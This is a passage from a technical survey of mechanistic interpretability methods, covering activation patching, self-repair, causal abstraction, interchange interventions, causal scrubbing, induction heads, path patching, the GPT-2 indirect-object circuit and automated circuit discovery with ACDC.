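The metric also affects where an effect appears to be. Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL while the model recalled a fact about a named subject. The effect at the last token of the name was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. They prefer the logit difference, partly because it cancels out any component that raises the logits of all names equally.

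### When two components can do the same job

Even with a good metric and a good pair of inputs, patching in one direction can lead to the opposite conclusion from patching in the other. Suppose the output depends on two components, A and B, which are both 1 on input P and 0 on input Q.

| Experiment | If the output is "A or B" | If the output is "A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| Run Q, but give A its value from P | 0 becomes 1 | stays 0 |
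| Run P, but give A its value from Q | stays 1 | 1 becomes 0 |

Patching B gives the same results. Under "or", each component looks sufficient for the output in the first experiment and irrelevant in the second, even though setting both to 0 would change the answer. Under "and", each looks irrelevant in the first experiment and necessary in the second.

If P is the input on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, Heimersheim and Nanda call the first experiment denoising and the second noising. Denoising tests whether an activation is enough to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour. They warn that denoising a late component can fully restore the behaviour on its own, because its saved activation already includes the effects of earlier components, which may then look unimportant.

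Philosophers have long discussed the "or" case as a problem for theories that define a cause as something the effect would not have happened without. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that redundancy is very common in neural networks, so any method that intervenes on one component at a time will systematically miss causes.

### Self-repair

GPT-2 small has a well-known case of such redundancy. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three name movers together in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference of 2.57 changed by only 0.28. Wang and colleagues had already found eight "backup" heads whose contribution grows when the name movers are gone. Ablating the backup heads along with the name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

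McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model. On 1,209 prompts about facts, they measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, then resample-ablated the layer and measured how far the logit fell. For most layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, even though ablation can also break later layers. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLPs that normally reduce the top answer's logit reduced it less. At middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

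McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as the cause, therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Later work made the picture less tidy. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text. Self-repair was common in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Possibly 30% of it came from the normalisation alone. If a head's direct contribution changes by Δd and the divisor goes from ρ to ρ′, then with no other component responding

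change in logit = (ρ/ρ′ − 1) × logit + (ρ/ρ′) × Δd

In an invented example, the logit starts at 15, Δd is −0.5 and ρ/ρ′ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss.

Ahmad and colleagues question whether the rest is "repair" at all. They changed the dose at one or two neurons that carry a model's true-or-false verdict, and measured how much later neurons and other directions contributed to the verdict. A backup that switches on when something breaks should stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contributions followed a straight line:

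E(λ) = own + γλ

This held for 68 of the 81 directions they tested in four models. Of those 68, 52 had a negative slope γ, so they contribute more as the main signal weakens. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two further doses with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary and John task followed the law, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these components already oppose the main signal in the intact model, and that ablation only releases this opposition.

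The straight line is good evidence against a switch, but weaker evidence that a component was doing anything in the intact model, because a component with own = −γ contributes zero there and still follows the law. The main experiments also cover only one task, and a straight line fits only for doses between −1 and 1.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that components oppose each other in ordinary runs, without ablation. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. Adjacent layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this can't explain its backup heads.

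Whichever account is right, backup components make it hard to list the components that matter. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can get the same score as an irrelevant component on every measure that tests components one at a time in the intact model. They instead ablate a known set of heads first, then rank the other heads by how much their ablation effects grow. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking identified the eight backup heads with a score of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. But the researcher must already know which heads to remove first. With other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40.

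### Interaction effects

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, treat the "or" case, the "and" case and self-repair as examples of one quantity. Let Y(P) and Y(Q) be the outputs on the two inputs, and M the component being patched. The two directions of patching then estimate different effects:

- Denoising gives the pure indirect effect, PIE = Y(Q, with M from P) − Y(Q).
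- Noising gives what they call the natural indirect effect, NIE = Y(P) − Y(P, with M from Q).

Vig and colleagues used the name NIE for what is called the PIE here. The interaction effect is the difference between the two, INT = NIE − PIE. It measures how much M's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing P or Q. In the table above, "or" gives a PIE of 1, an NIE of 0 and an INT of −1, while "and" gives a PIE of 0, an NIE of 1 and an INT of +1.

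Interactions are hard to avoid in a transformer because the residual stream always carries information around the component. Let δ_M be the change in M's output between Q and P, and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output over the region between the four runs. The PIE is the gain from moving M while the bypass stays at Q, and the NIE is the same gain with the bypass at P. Their difference is therefore the amount by which the gain changes as the bypass moves, which is what a mixed second derivative measures. If the later layers are linear over this region, the interaction is zero. It also tends to be small when the two inputs are very similar, which helps to explain why Vig and colleagues' direct and indirect effects for attention heads nearly added up to the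 total.

In GPT-2 small, NIE and PIE ranked the heads almost identically on a grammar task where the inputs differed in one word (a rank correlation of 0.996). When all the names in the Mary and John task changed, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15. The name mover with the largest PIE, 2.575, had an INT of −2.281, so its NIE was 0.294 and it ranked twelfth by that measure. Ranking by PIE instead underrates the heads that detect the repeated name. Their PIE was close to zero because the base input has three different names, which leaves the later heads no repetition to use.

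Interactions between groups of heads can be larger still. Ablating the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference while the circuit is intact (ablating them lowers it by 1.44) but push towards the wrong name once the circuit is ablated.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose measuring the interaction and reporting it as a diagnostic, rather than correcting for it. This requires patching each component in both directions. A value near zero means that the component's effect is the same on either input. When the value is large, the result depends on the state of the rest of the model, and a ranking of single components may miss part of the mechanism.

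However, the diagnostic doesn't show which other components are involved. Ablating the name movers barely changed the effects of three of the four backup heads that behave much like name movers, even though all four have negative interactions, which would suggest that they duplicate the name movers' work. Another backup head had an INT of only −0.07, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were ablated. Finding that relationship still required ablating the heads together, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of components.

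## 2021 to 2022: testing whether a network carries out a stated algorithm

Activation patching measures how much swapping activations changes the output, without specifying what the new output should be, so it can't tell one algorithm from another. From 2020, a group at Stanford used a more demanding test. They wrote the suspected algorithm as a small causal model, then checked whether each swap in the network gave the output that the causal model predicted.

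### Two descriptions of one system

The theory behind this came from general work on causality. A computer, for example, has one description in terms of bits of memory and a coarser one in terms of the assembly code it runs. Rubenstein and colleagues asked in 2017 when two causal models can both be true of the same system. Their answer, the exact transformation, uses two translations. One, τ, turns a complete state of the detailed model into a state of the simpler one. The other, ω, does the same for interventions. The models agree if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. In the notation that Geiger and colleagues use in *Causal Abstraction*, whose final version appeared in 2025,

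τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

where L is the low-level model, H the high-level model and i any intervention that ω covers. Lᵢ is L after that intervention, and Solve gives the values of all variables once the model has run.

In 2019, Beckers and Halpern added the restriction that each high-level variable must have its own group of low-level variables. An alignment is then a pair (Π, π).

- Π sorts the low-level variables into groups that don't overlap. Each high-level variable X has a group Π_X, and one leftover group holds everything that the high-level model ignores.
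- π_X maps the values of the group Π_X to values of X.

These two ingredients determine τ and ω. H is a constructive abstraction of L under the alignment if the equation holds for every intervention on whole groups that the maps cover.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. Its inputs are four numbers, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The high-level model has a variable B₁ (does x₁ equal x₂?), a variable B₂ (does x₃ equal x₄?) and an output C (does B₁ equal B₂?). The network's first layer computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), and two more neurons do the same for the second pair. If p is the sum of the first two neurons and q the sum of the other two, the later layers compute

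y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

and the answer is "true" when y is 0. With one matching pair, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer is "false". With two matching pairs or none, y is 0.

B₁'s group is the first two neurons. They are (0, 0) when the pair matches and (1, 0) or (0, 1) when it doesn't, so π maps (0, 0) to "true" and the other two states to "false". π can treat those two states as the same because replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) leaves p, and therefore the answer, unchanged. The second layer goes into the leftover group.

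### A network that adds three numbers

Nobody can read an algorithm off the weights of a large trained network this way, so *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tests for one by experiment. The paper's example is a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, each from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c. The researcher picks a part of the network, K, that might hold S.

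An interchange intervention runs the network on the base input but gives K its value from the source input. The researcher makes the same swap on S in the high-level model, and the two outputs should agree:

N(base, with K from source) = H(base, with S from source)

If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), then S is 9 on the source, so the high-level model predicts 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 6 would mean the swap made no difference, either because K doesn't carry S or because another part of the network makes up for the change. An output of 15, the source's own total, would suggest that K carries information about all three numbers. Geiger, Lu and colleagues give an example in which both outcomes occur. Three neurons hold a + b, a + b + c and c, and the output copies the second. Swapping the first neuron leaves the output at 6, even though a probe can read a + b perfectly from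 it, while swapping the second gives 15.

An output of 12 is what the hypothesis predicts, but this pair of inputs can't confirm it. Consider a rival algorithm with T = b + c and output = a + T. If K holds T, the prediction is 1 + 11, which is also 12. Each source number is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so bringing over any two of them adds 6. A source with uneven differences separates the rivals:

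| What K carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a + b | 12 | 9 |
| b + c | 12 | 12 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 13 |

The full test therefore runs over all pairs. The 1,000 possible inputs give a million ordered pairs. If every swap succeeds, both for S and for the place that holds c, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network.

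Even if every test passes, this shows only that K supplies the rest of the network with a + b, not that the addition has already happened by that point. A layer that stored 4 and 5 side by side, for a later layer to add, would also pass every time, because π can map all pairs with the same sum to one value.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks rarely pass on every pair, so researchers need a graded measure. The usual one, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), dates from 2022. It is the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output:

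IIA = E[ 1{ N(base, with K from source) = H(base, with S from source) } ]

The term in braces is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over pairs. If the base and source are always the same input, swaps change nothing, and IIA reduces to how often the network and the high-level model agree on ordinary inputs.

A raw IIA should be compared with a baseline. Suppose K has no effect and the network always answers correctly. A swap still counts as a success whenever the high-level model predicts no change. If all inputs are equally common, this happens for 6.7% of base-source pairs in the addition task (those with the same a + b) and for half of them in the task with two matching pairs. An IIA of 60% would therefore be interesting in the addition task but close to worthless in the matching task.

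IIA also compares only outputs. A researcher could add a variable that doesn't affect the high-level model's output and align it with neurons that don't affect the network's output, without lowering the IIA score.

### The language inference experiment

Geiger, Richardson and Potts had introduced interchange interventions in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020). They tried them at 36 locations in BERT on sentences with negation, and the largest set of examples on which the network behaved like their algorithm contained 98 examples. The 2021 experiment used a harder task. A network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One contradictory pair is "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread".

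The sentences came from templates, and a program computed the labels by working up a tree, comparing the two sentences word by word, then phrase by phrase, until it reached the relation between the whole sentences. The high-level models were based on this program. Each kept one intermediate variable from the tree, such as the relation between the object phrases "stale bread" and "bread", and computed the answer from that variable and the remaining words.

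Geiger, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the task, and it labelled 88.5% of the test examples correctly, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM, an older recurrent network. For each of 13 variables, they tried dozens of locations in BERT's twelve layers. At each location they ran all million swaps among 1,000 examples that BERT had labelled correctly.

Before adopting IIA, they linked two examples if swapping in both directions gave the predicted labels, then looked for the largest set in which every example was linked to every other. The abstraction holds without exception on such a set. They also required at least one swap in the set to change the predicted label, since otherwise the variable might have no effect on it.

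The best result was for the relation between the object phrases, in the fourth layer at the position of the first sentence's object adjective, where the largest set contained 383 of the 1,000 examples (38.3%). The largest sets for the other twelve variables contained between 5.5% and 21.4% of the examples. No variable exceeded 2.5% in the LSTM.

A set of 383 examples involves over 146,000 swaps, all with the predicted result, which is hard to attribute to chance. But Geiger, Lu and colleagues chose the set after seeing the results, and nothing in the high-level model explains why the other 617 examples don't belong to it. Requiring one swap that changes the label is also a weak condition. The researchers tried 22 alternative hypotheses, in which the variable depended on one more word, or on one or two fewer. All did worse, but some only narrowly. Adding the first sentence's subject noun,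 for example, still gave a set of 372.

Probes found the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location, even with Hewitt and Liang's control for memorisation, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers have to guess which alignments to test and may miss a structure that is there. One response was to train the network to match the high-level model. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains BERT to give the high-level model's output after each swap, in the hope that a network taught to represent the relation fully would solve the task perfectly. The other, from 2023, was to learn the location by optimisation.

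### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a hypothesis by changing what the hypothesis implies should not matter. It replaces activations only with others that are equivalent under the hypothesis, so the network should perform as well as before if the hypothesis is right. An interchange intervention, by contrast, usually brings in a new value of S, which should change the output.

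For the addition network, with base (1, 2, 3), one run goes like this:

1. S is 3, so take K's activation from a random input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as (0, 3, 8).
2. Take the activation that supposedly holds c from a random input that ends in 3, such as (7, 1, 3).
3. Give everything that the hypothesis leaves out its value on some other random input.
4. Apply the same rule further back, so that the parts feeding K also get their values from different inputs that agree on a or on b.

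If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 6. If K held b + c instead, step 1 would have brought in 3 + 8 = 11 in place of 5, and the answer would be wrong. Because all the replacements happen at once, the method gives one score for the whole hypothesis. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported this score as "performance recovered". In its first test, 100% was the intact model's loss and 0% was the loss with shuffled labels.

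That test used a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. According to the hypothesis, two heads check that the string opens with "(" and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a third checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. The score was 88% when the hypothesis also specified where the first two heads get their information, 84% when it specified this for the third head instead, and 72% when it specified both. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, and testing the most detailed one mixed up to 51 inputs in a single run.

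The second test concerned induction in a two-layer model without MLPs. Induction means continuing a repeated sequence, such as predicting "B" after "A B … A". A simple account of the heads recovered only 35%. Redwood Research then revised the account so that the heads could match three tokens in a row instead of one, and added more routes from the first layer, which raised the score to 86%.

It is unclear how good 86% is. Some months later, one of the researchers commented under the post, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." In a later review, an author described the work's main contribution as negative results about interpretability, and said that these had led the team to stop working on the subject. Another commenter replied that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well. The low scores may therefore be due more to the explanations of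 language models available in 2022 than to the test.

### Which false hypotheses each test can catch

Suppose the addition network really does store a + b at K and then add c. The two tests disagree about some false descriptions of it:

| False hypothesis | IIA, swapping K | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| K holds b + c | Rejects | Rejects |
| K holds a + b, and the output is (a + b) × c | Rejects (predicts 27, gets 12) | Accepts |
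| K holds all three numbers | Rejects (predicts 15, gets 12) | May accept |
| K holds a + b, and c takes a route that it doesn't in fact take | Accepts | Rejects |

Scrubbing accepts the multiplication hypothesis because it uses the high-level model only to choose which inputs count as equivalent. Geiger and colleagues stress that scrubbing never intervenes on the high-level model, so it doesn't test what a change in S would do. In the extreme case, a hypothesis that every part of the network depends on the entire input allows no real replacements, so it scores 100% on any network.

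Scrubbing does better in the last row because it randomises whatever the hypothesis leaves out. Swapping K alone keeps the rest of the network at its base values, so a route that the researcher has missed keeps working and goes unnoticed. A separate swap at the supposed location of c would expose the mistake, but only if the researcher runs it.

Neither test can distinguish two variables that always have the same value in the data, such as the repeated name and the subject of the last clause in the Mary and John sentences.

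Scrubbing can also make an incomplete hypothesis score too well. Redwood Research give the example of the heads in GPT-2 small that make the right name less likely. If the hypothesis omits them, scrubbing replaces their outputs with ones from other sentences, which mostly make other names less likely. The model then does better than it should, which can hide gaps in the explanation. Redwood Research suggest letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever that changes the score most. In the worst case, the computation needed for scrubbing also grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

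### One framework for the other methods

By 2025 researchers had many methods for intervening on networks but no common vocabulary for them. In the final version of *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues describe most of them as tests of a high-level model, often a very small one.

| Method | High-level model or operation |
|---|---|
| Activation patching, mediation analysis | Input → component → output |
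| Ablation, concept erasure, circuit tests, causal scrubbing | Input → output ← switch |
| Interchange interventions for a stated algorithm | The algorithm, with its own variables |
| Probes, sparse autoencoders | A change of coordinates, before any test |
| Steering | An intervention on a high-level variable, made to control behaviour |

In the first row, a component carries the whole effect of the input exactly when the high-level model needs no direct arrow from input to output. The "switch" in the second row has two values, for whether the researcher has ablated the chosen parts. That row's high-level model has no variable for the concept itself, so an ablation can show that the network uses a concept such as gender, but not how.

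Sparse autoencoders fit the framework less well. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If it rebuilt every activation perfectly, its features would be an equivalent set of variables for the same network. Its reconstruction is never perfect, so Geiger and colleagues count it as an approximation. A probe's directions likewise give some of the axes of a new coordinate system.

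The theory had to define interventions more broadly to cover such methods. An ordinary intervention sets a variable to a constant, but a concept may be spread over many coordinates that also encode other things. Geiger and colleagues use digits to illustrate the broader definition. Setting the tens digit of a number to 9 turns 347 into 397 and 512 into 592, so the new number depends on the old one. Yet the operation behaves like an ordinary intervention on a variable called "tens digit". Changes to different digits give the same result in any order, and a second change to the same digit overrides the first. Any set of operations with these two properties defines variables that a researcher can intervene on separately. Setting the coordinate along one direction of an activation works the same way.

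The framework also lets researchers compare degrees of success. They choose how to measure the distance between the predicted and actual states, which interventions to sample, and how to summarise the results. IIA measures exact agreement between outputs and averages it over the interventions. Researchers could instead measure distance with a logit difference, or report the largest error over all interventions, which would suit a setting where a single failure is dangerous. The theory doesn't determine which choice is right, and two papers can both report "faithfulness" while measuring different things.

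### What it takes to carry out a computation

The question of whether a network runs an algorithm is older than neural network interpretability. Philosophers in the 1960s proposed that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be matched, step by step, to the computation's states. Such a match is too easy to find, because even a rock warming in the sun passes through a long series of distinct states that can be labeled as the successive steps of any program. David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that the system must also have parts whose causal relations mirror those of the program.

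Geiger, Harding and Icard propose causal abstraction as the precise form of that requirement. A system implements a computation if the computation, written as a causal model, is an abstraction of the system. The labelled rock fails because its labels describe only what happened. If the rock had been in the state labelled "S = 9" instead of the one labelled "S = 3", nothing ensures that its later states would have changed as the program requires. On this view, an algorithmic explanation is a kind of causal explanation and must correctly predict the effects of interventions. Some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, reject that premise.

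The account still leaves open which translations to allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard show why this matters with a second circuit for the task with two pairs. Its variable D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and its variable D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂. No single variable records whether the second pair matches, but comparing D₁ with D₂ reveals it, because D₂ is true exactly when both pairs match or neither does. If we replace D₂ with a new variable for "D₁ equals D₂", the second circuit becomes the first, with D₁ as B₁ and the new variable as B₂. Setting B₂ to "true" in the first circuit therefore amounts to making D₂ equal to D₁ in the second.

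Whether the second circuit checks the second pair therefore depends on whether this relabelling is fair. There is a case for allowing it, because it is simple and loses no information. But the more translations researchers allow, the more algorithms and internal representations they must credit to the same system, and later work proved that the test becomes trivial if translations are unrestricted. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that studying generalisation and prediction is the way to make progress on these questions.

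## 2021 to 2023: tracing paths between attention heads

A researcher must already have an algorithm in mind to run an interchange intervention. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues started instead from the weights of very small transformers, which they multiplied out to see which components could pass information to which. A year later, Wang and colleagues swapped activations to follow such connections through GPT-2 small, and by 2023 researchers had automated much of the search.

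### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head has four weight matrices, but they always act in pairs. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the match score between position i and an earlier position j is

(xᵢ W_Q) · (xⱼ W_K) = xᵢ W_QK xⱼᵀ, where W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ

and the vector that the head copies from position j is xⱼ W_OV, where W_OV = W_V W_O. The QK matrix determines where the head looks, and the OV matrix determines what it copies from there.

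In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, the stream that a head reads contains only embeddings. Elhage and colleagues could therefore turn both matrices into tables with one row and one column per token in the vocabulary. One table gives the attention score from every token back to every other token. The other shows how attending to each token changes every logit. With about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so nobody can understand the whole model by reading them, but individual entries are easy to interpret.

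The tables also explain some odd mistakes. If a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This is because the words its OV table promotes depend only on "keep", not on whether the current word is "in" or "at".

In a two-layer model, the input to a second-layer head includes the outputs of the first-layer heads. A first-layer head can therefore affect a second-layer head's queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change which positions the later head attends to, while V-composition changes the information it moves from those positions. In V-composition, the two heads act like a single head with attention pattern A₂A₁ and OV matrix W_OV¹W_OV². Attention rollout also multiplies attention patterns this way but leaves out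 the OV matrices.

### The induction head, token by token

Elhage and colleagues found an important use of composition in their two-layer models: the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. For example, after the text "cat blue seven cat", the next word should be "blue". A "previous token head" in the first layer reads from the position before its own and writes that information into the stream. The induction head in the second layer then has a query for "cat" at the fourth position. The scores below are invented.

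| Position | Token | Added by the previous token head | Score with the query "cat" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | nothing | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | blue | "comes after cat" | 5 | 0.98 |
| 3 | seven | "comes after blue" | 0 | 0.01 |
| 4 | cat | "comes after seven" | 0 | 0.01 |

The induction head puts nearly all its attention on position 2. Its OV matrix copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of "blue". If the text continues with "blue", the query at position 5 matches the key at position 3, and the head copies "seven".

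This is K-composition. The stream at position j contains eⱼ₋₁W_OV(prev), the embedding of the token before it as copied by the previous token head. The match score therefore includes the term

eᵢ W_QK (eⱼ₋₁ W_OV(prev))ᵀ

which is large if the token at i is the same as the token just before j. A head in a one-layer model can't do this, because its key at "blue" has no information about the preceding word.

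Elhage and colleagues tested the account on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are no help. The induction heads still looked at the right places. They also checked the matrices. A positive eigenvalue of the expanded OV table means that some mixture of tokens raises its own logits, which is roughly what copying is. For induction heads, the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive, both for copying and for matching the current token to the shifted key. (Their original diagram of composition strengths contained an error from a software bug, but the test on random tokens doesn't depend on it.)

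In the induction head example, an attention map correctly shows that position 4 attends to "blue", but not that another head made this possible by first writing to the residual stream at "blue". Tracing paths between attention heads reveals that step but leaves out the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### Path patching

Multiplying out the weights is impractical for GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers with MLPs between the heads. Wang and colleagues measured the connections by intervention instead. Ordinary activation patching can't isolate a connection, because a head's new output reaches every later component. Path patching changes only what a chosen sender contributes to a chosen receiver:

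1. Run the model on the base input and on the source input, and save every head's output.
2. Run the base input again with the sender's output from the source input. Hold all other heads at their base values and let the MLPs recompute. Record what the receiver would now get as its query, key or value.
3. Run the base input once more, replace only that query, key or value with the recorded one, and let everything after it recompute.

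If the logit difference falls in the last run, the answer depends on this connection. Freezing the other heads in step 2 stops the change from reaching the receiver through them, although it can still pass through MLPs. The receiver can also be the final stream, in which case the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later generalised the method to any number of paths at once.

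### The circuit for the Mary and John sentence

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. Their source inputs were the same sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice. They first looked for heads that directly affect the answer, then for heads that affect the queries of those heads, and so on back to the early layers. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

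| Class | Heads | Active at | Looks mainly at | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | "went" | first "John" | Mark "went" as the word after "John" |
| Induction heads | 4 | second "John" | "went" | Signal that John is repeated, and where he first occurred |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | Same signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | Steer the name movers away from John |
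| Name movers | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | Push against "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | final "to" | varies | Contribute more if the name movers are gone |

The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) act through the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues path-patched all four of these connections at once, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

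"Interpretability in the Wild" tested whether name movers copy names in general. It took the residual stream at a name's position early in the model and multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix. The name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

To find out whether the signal carries the name "John" or a pointer to his position, Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences. The logit difference started at 3.55. It fell to 1.77 when the patched signal had the wrong name but the right position, and to −0.99 when it had the right name but the wrong position. Across six combinations, a simple sum fitted well:

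logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here "position" is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. "Name" uses the same values for the name signal, plus 0 for an unrelated name. The heads therefore send both signals, but the position signal matters more. Adding text before the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged, so the position signal seems to encode the distance between the two Johns.

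This explanation is much more specific than a list of important heads, but it has gaps. In particular, Wang and colleagues didn't work out what the MLPs do. The model still performed well when they removed any single MLP after the first, but it failed when they removed all of them.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit C. Let M be the full model and F(C) the average logit difference after mean-ablating every head outside C.

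A circuit is faithful if it performs like the model on its own, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. For the 26 heads the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. Later papers often normalise faithfulness as (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's score, b is the model's score on the base inputs and b′ is its score on the source inputs. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model's score on the base inputs.

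A faithful circuit can still omit half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and gives the right answer if either one works. Each is perfectly faithful by itself. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when the same heads K are removed from both:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every subset K of C.

In the example, removing the first circuit leaves C empty, while M still works, so the test exposes the omission. There are too many subsets to test them all. The 26-head circuit did well on random subsets and on whole classes of heads, but a search that chose heads one by one to maximize the gap found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

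The minimality test checks whether each head v in the circuit C is needed. A head passes if there is a set K of other heads such that removing v along with K has a different effect from removing K alone, as measured by |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|. Every head passed, but the smallest effects were only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

Wang and colleagues compared the full circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and some of the weaker early heads. The simpler circuit had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, even though it omits heads known to affect the answer. Presumably the omissions partly cancel out, since some missing heads raise the logit difference and others lower it. The simpler circuit did worse than the full one on the completeness tests that used random subsets and whole classes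 of heads. A small faithfulness gap is therefore weak evidence that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

### A much smaller circuit for the same task

Transformers can also solve this task with a different circuit from GPT-2 small's. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers on a symbolic version with six names and 60 possible sequences. For example, given "John Mary John" followed by a marker, the model has to output "Mary". A model with a single head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. A one-layer model with two heads and no MLPs or normalisation solved the task perfectly.

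The first head's output points mostly in the direction of the two names added together, and the second head's mostly in the direction of the right name minus the wrong one. In the ideal case,

(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 × Mary.

No head has to mark John as repeated for a later head to use, as in GPT-2 small.

Adhikari describes the second head as attending to the third name and to whichever of the first two isn't repeated. But for a given pair of names in the first two positions, the ratio of the head's attention between them can't depend on which one is repeated, because in a one-layer model the query at the marker is always the same and the keys of the first two names don't depend on the third. The pattern in the averaged attention maps must therefore come from averaging over different names. The model more likely gets the right answers because the head subtracts the third name.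 When Adhikari made all the names identical, the head did attend mainly to the third position.

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, in which the heads composed mainly through queries and keys. The experiments show that a model can succeed at this task without a circuit like the one in GPT-2 small. They show little about natural text, because they cover one fixed format and the models trained on every possible sequence.

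### Pruning connections one at a time

Wang and colleagues' search took a lot of manual work. If we count each head's query, key and value as separate destinations, GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, or edges, between components: 31,320 into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the logits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced an algorithm, ACDC, that tests edges automatically.

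ACDC starts at the output and moves towards the input. At each component, it goes through the incoming edges one at a time, replacing the value each edge carries with its value on the source input. It then computes the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the full model's. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently and tests the next edge in the pruned network.

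ACDC kept 68 edges on a task where the model should continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

The accuracy depends heavily on the settings. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for recovering edges that people had already found, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the docstring task, a small model completes the documentation of a Python function.

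| Task | ACDC with KL divergence | ACDC with the task's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Greater than | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 |

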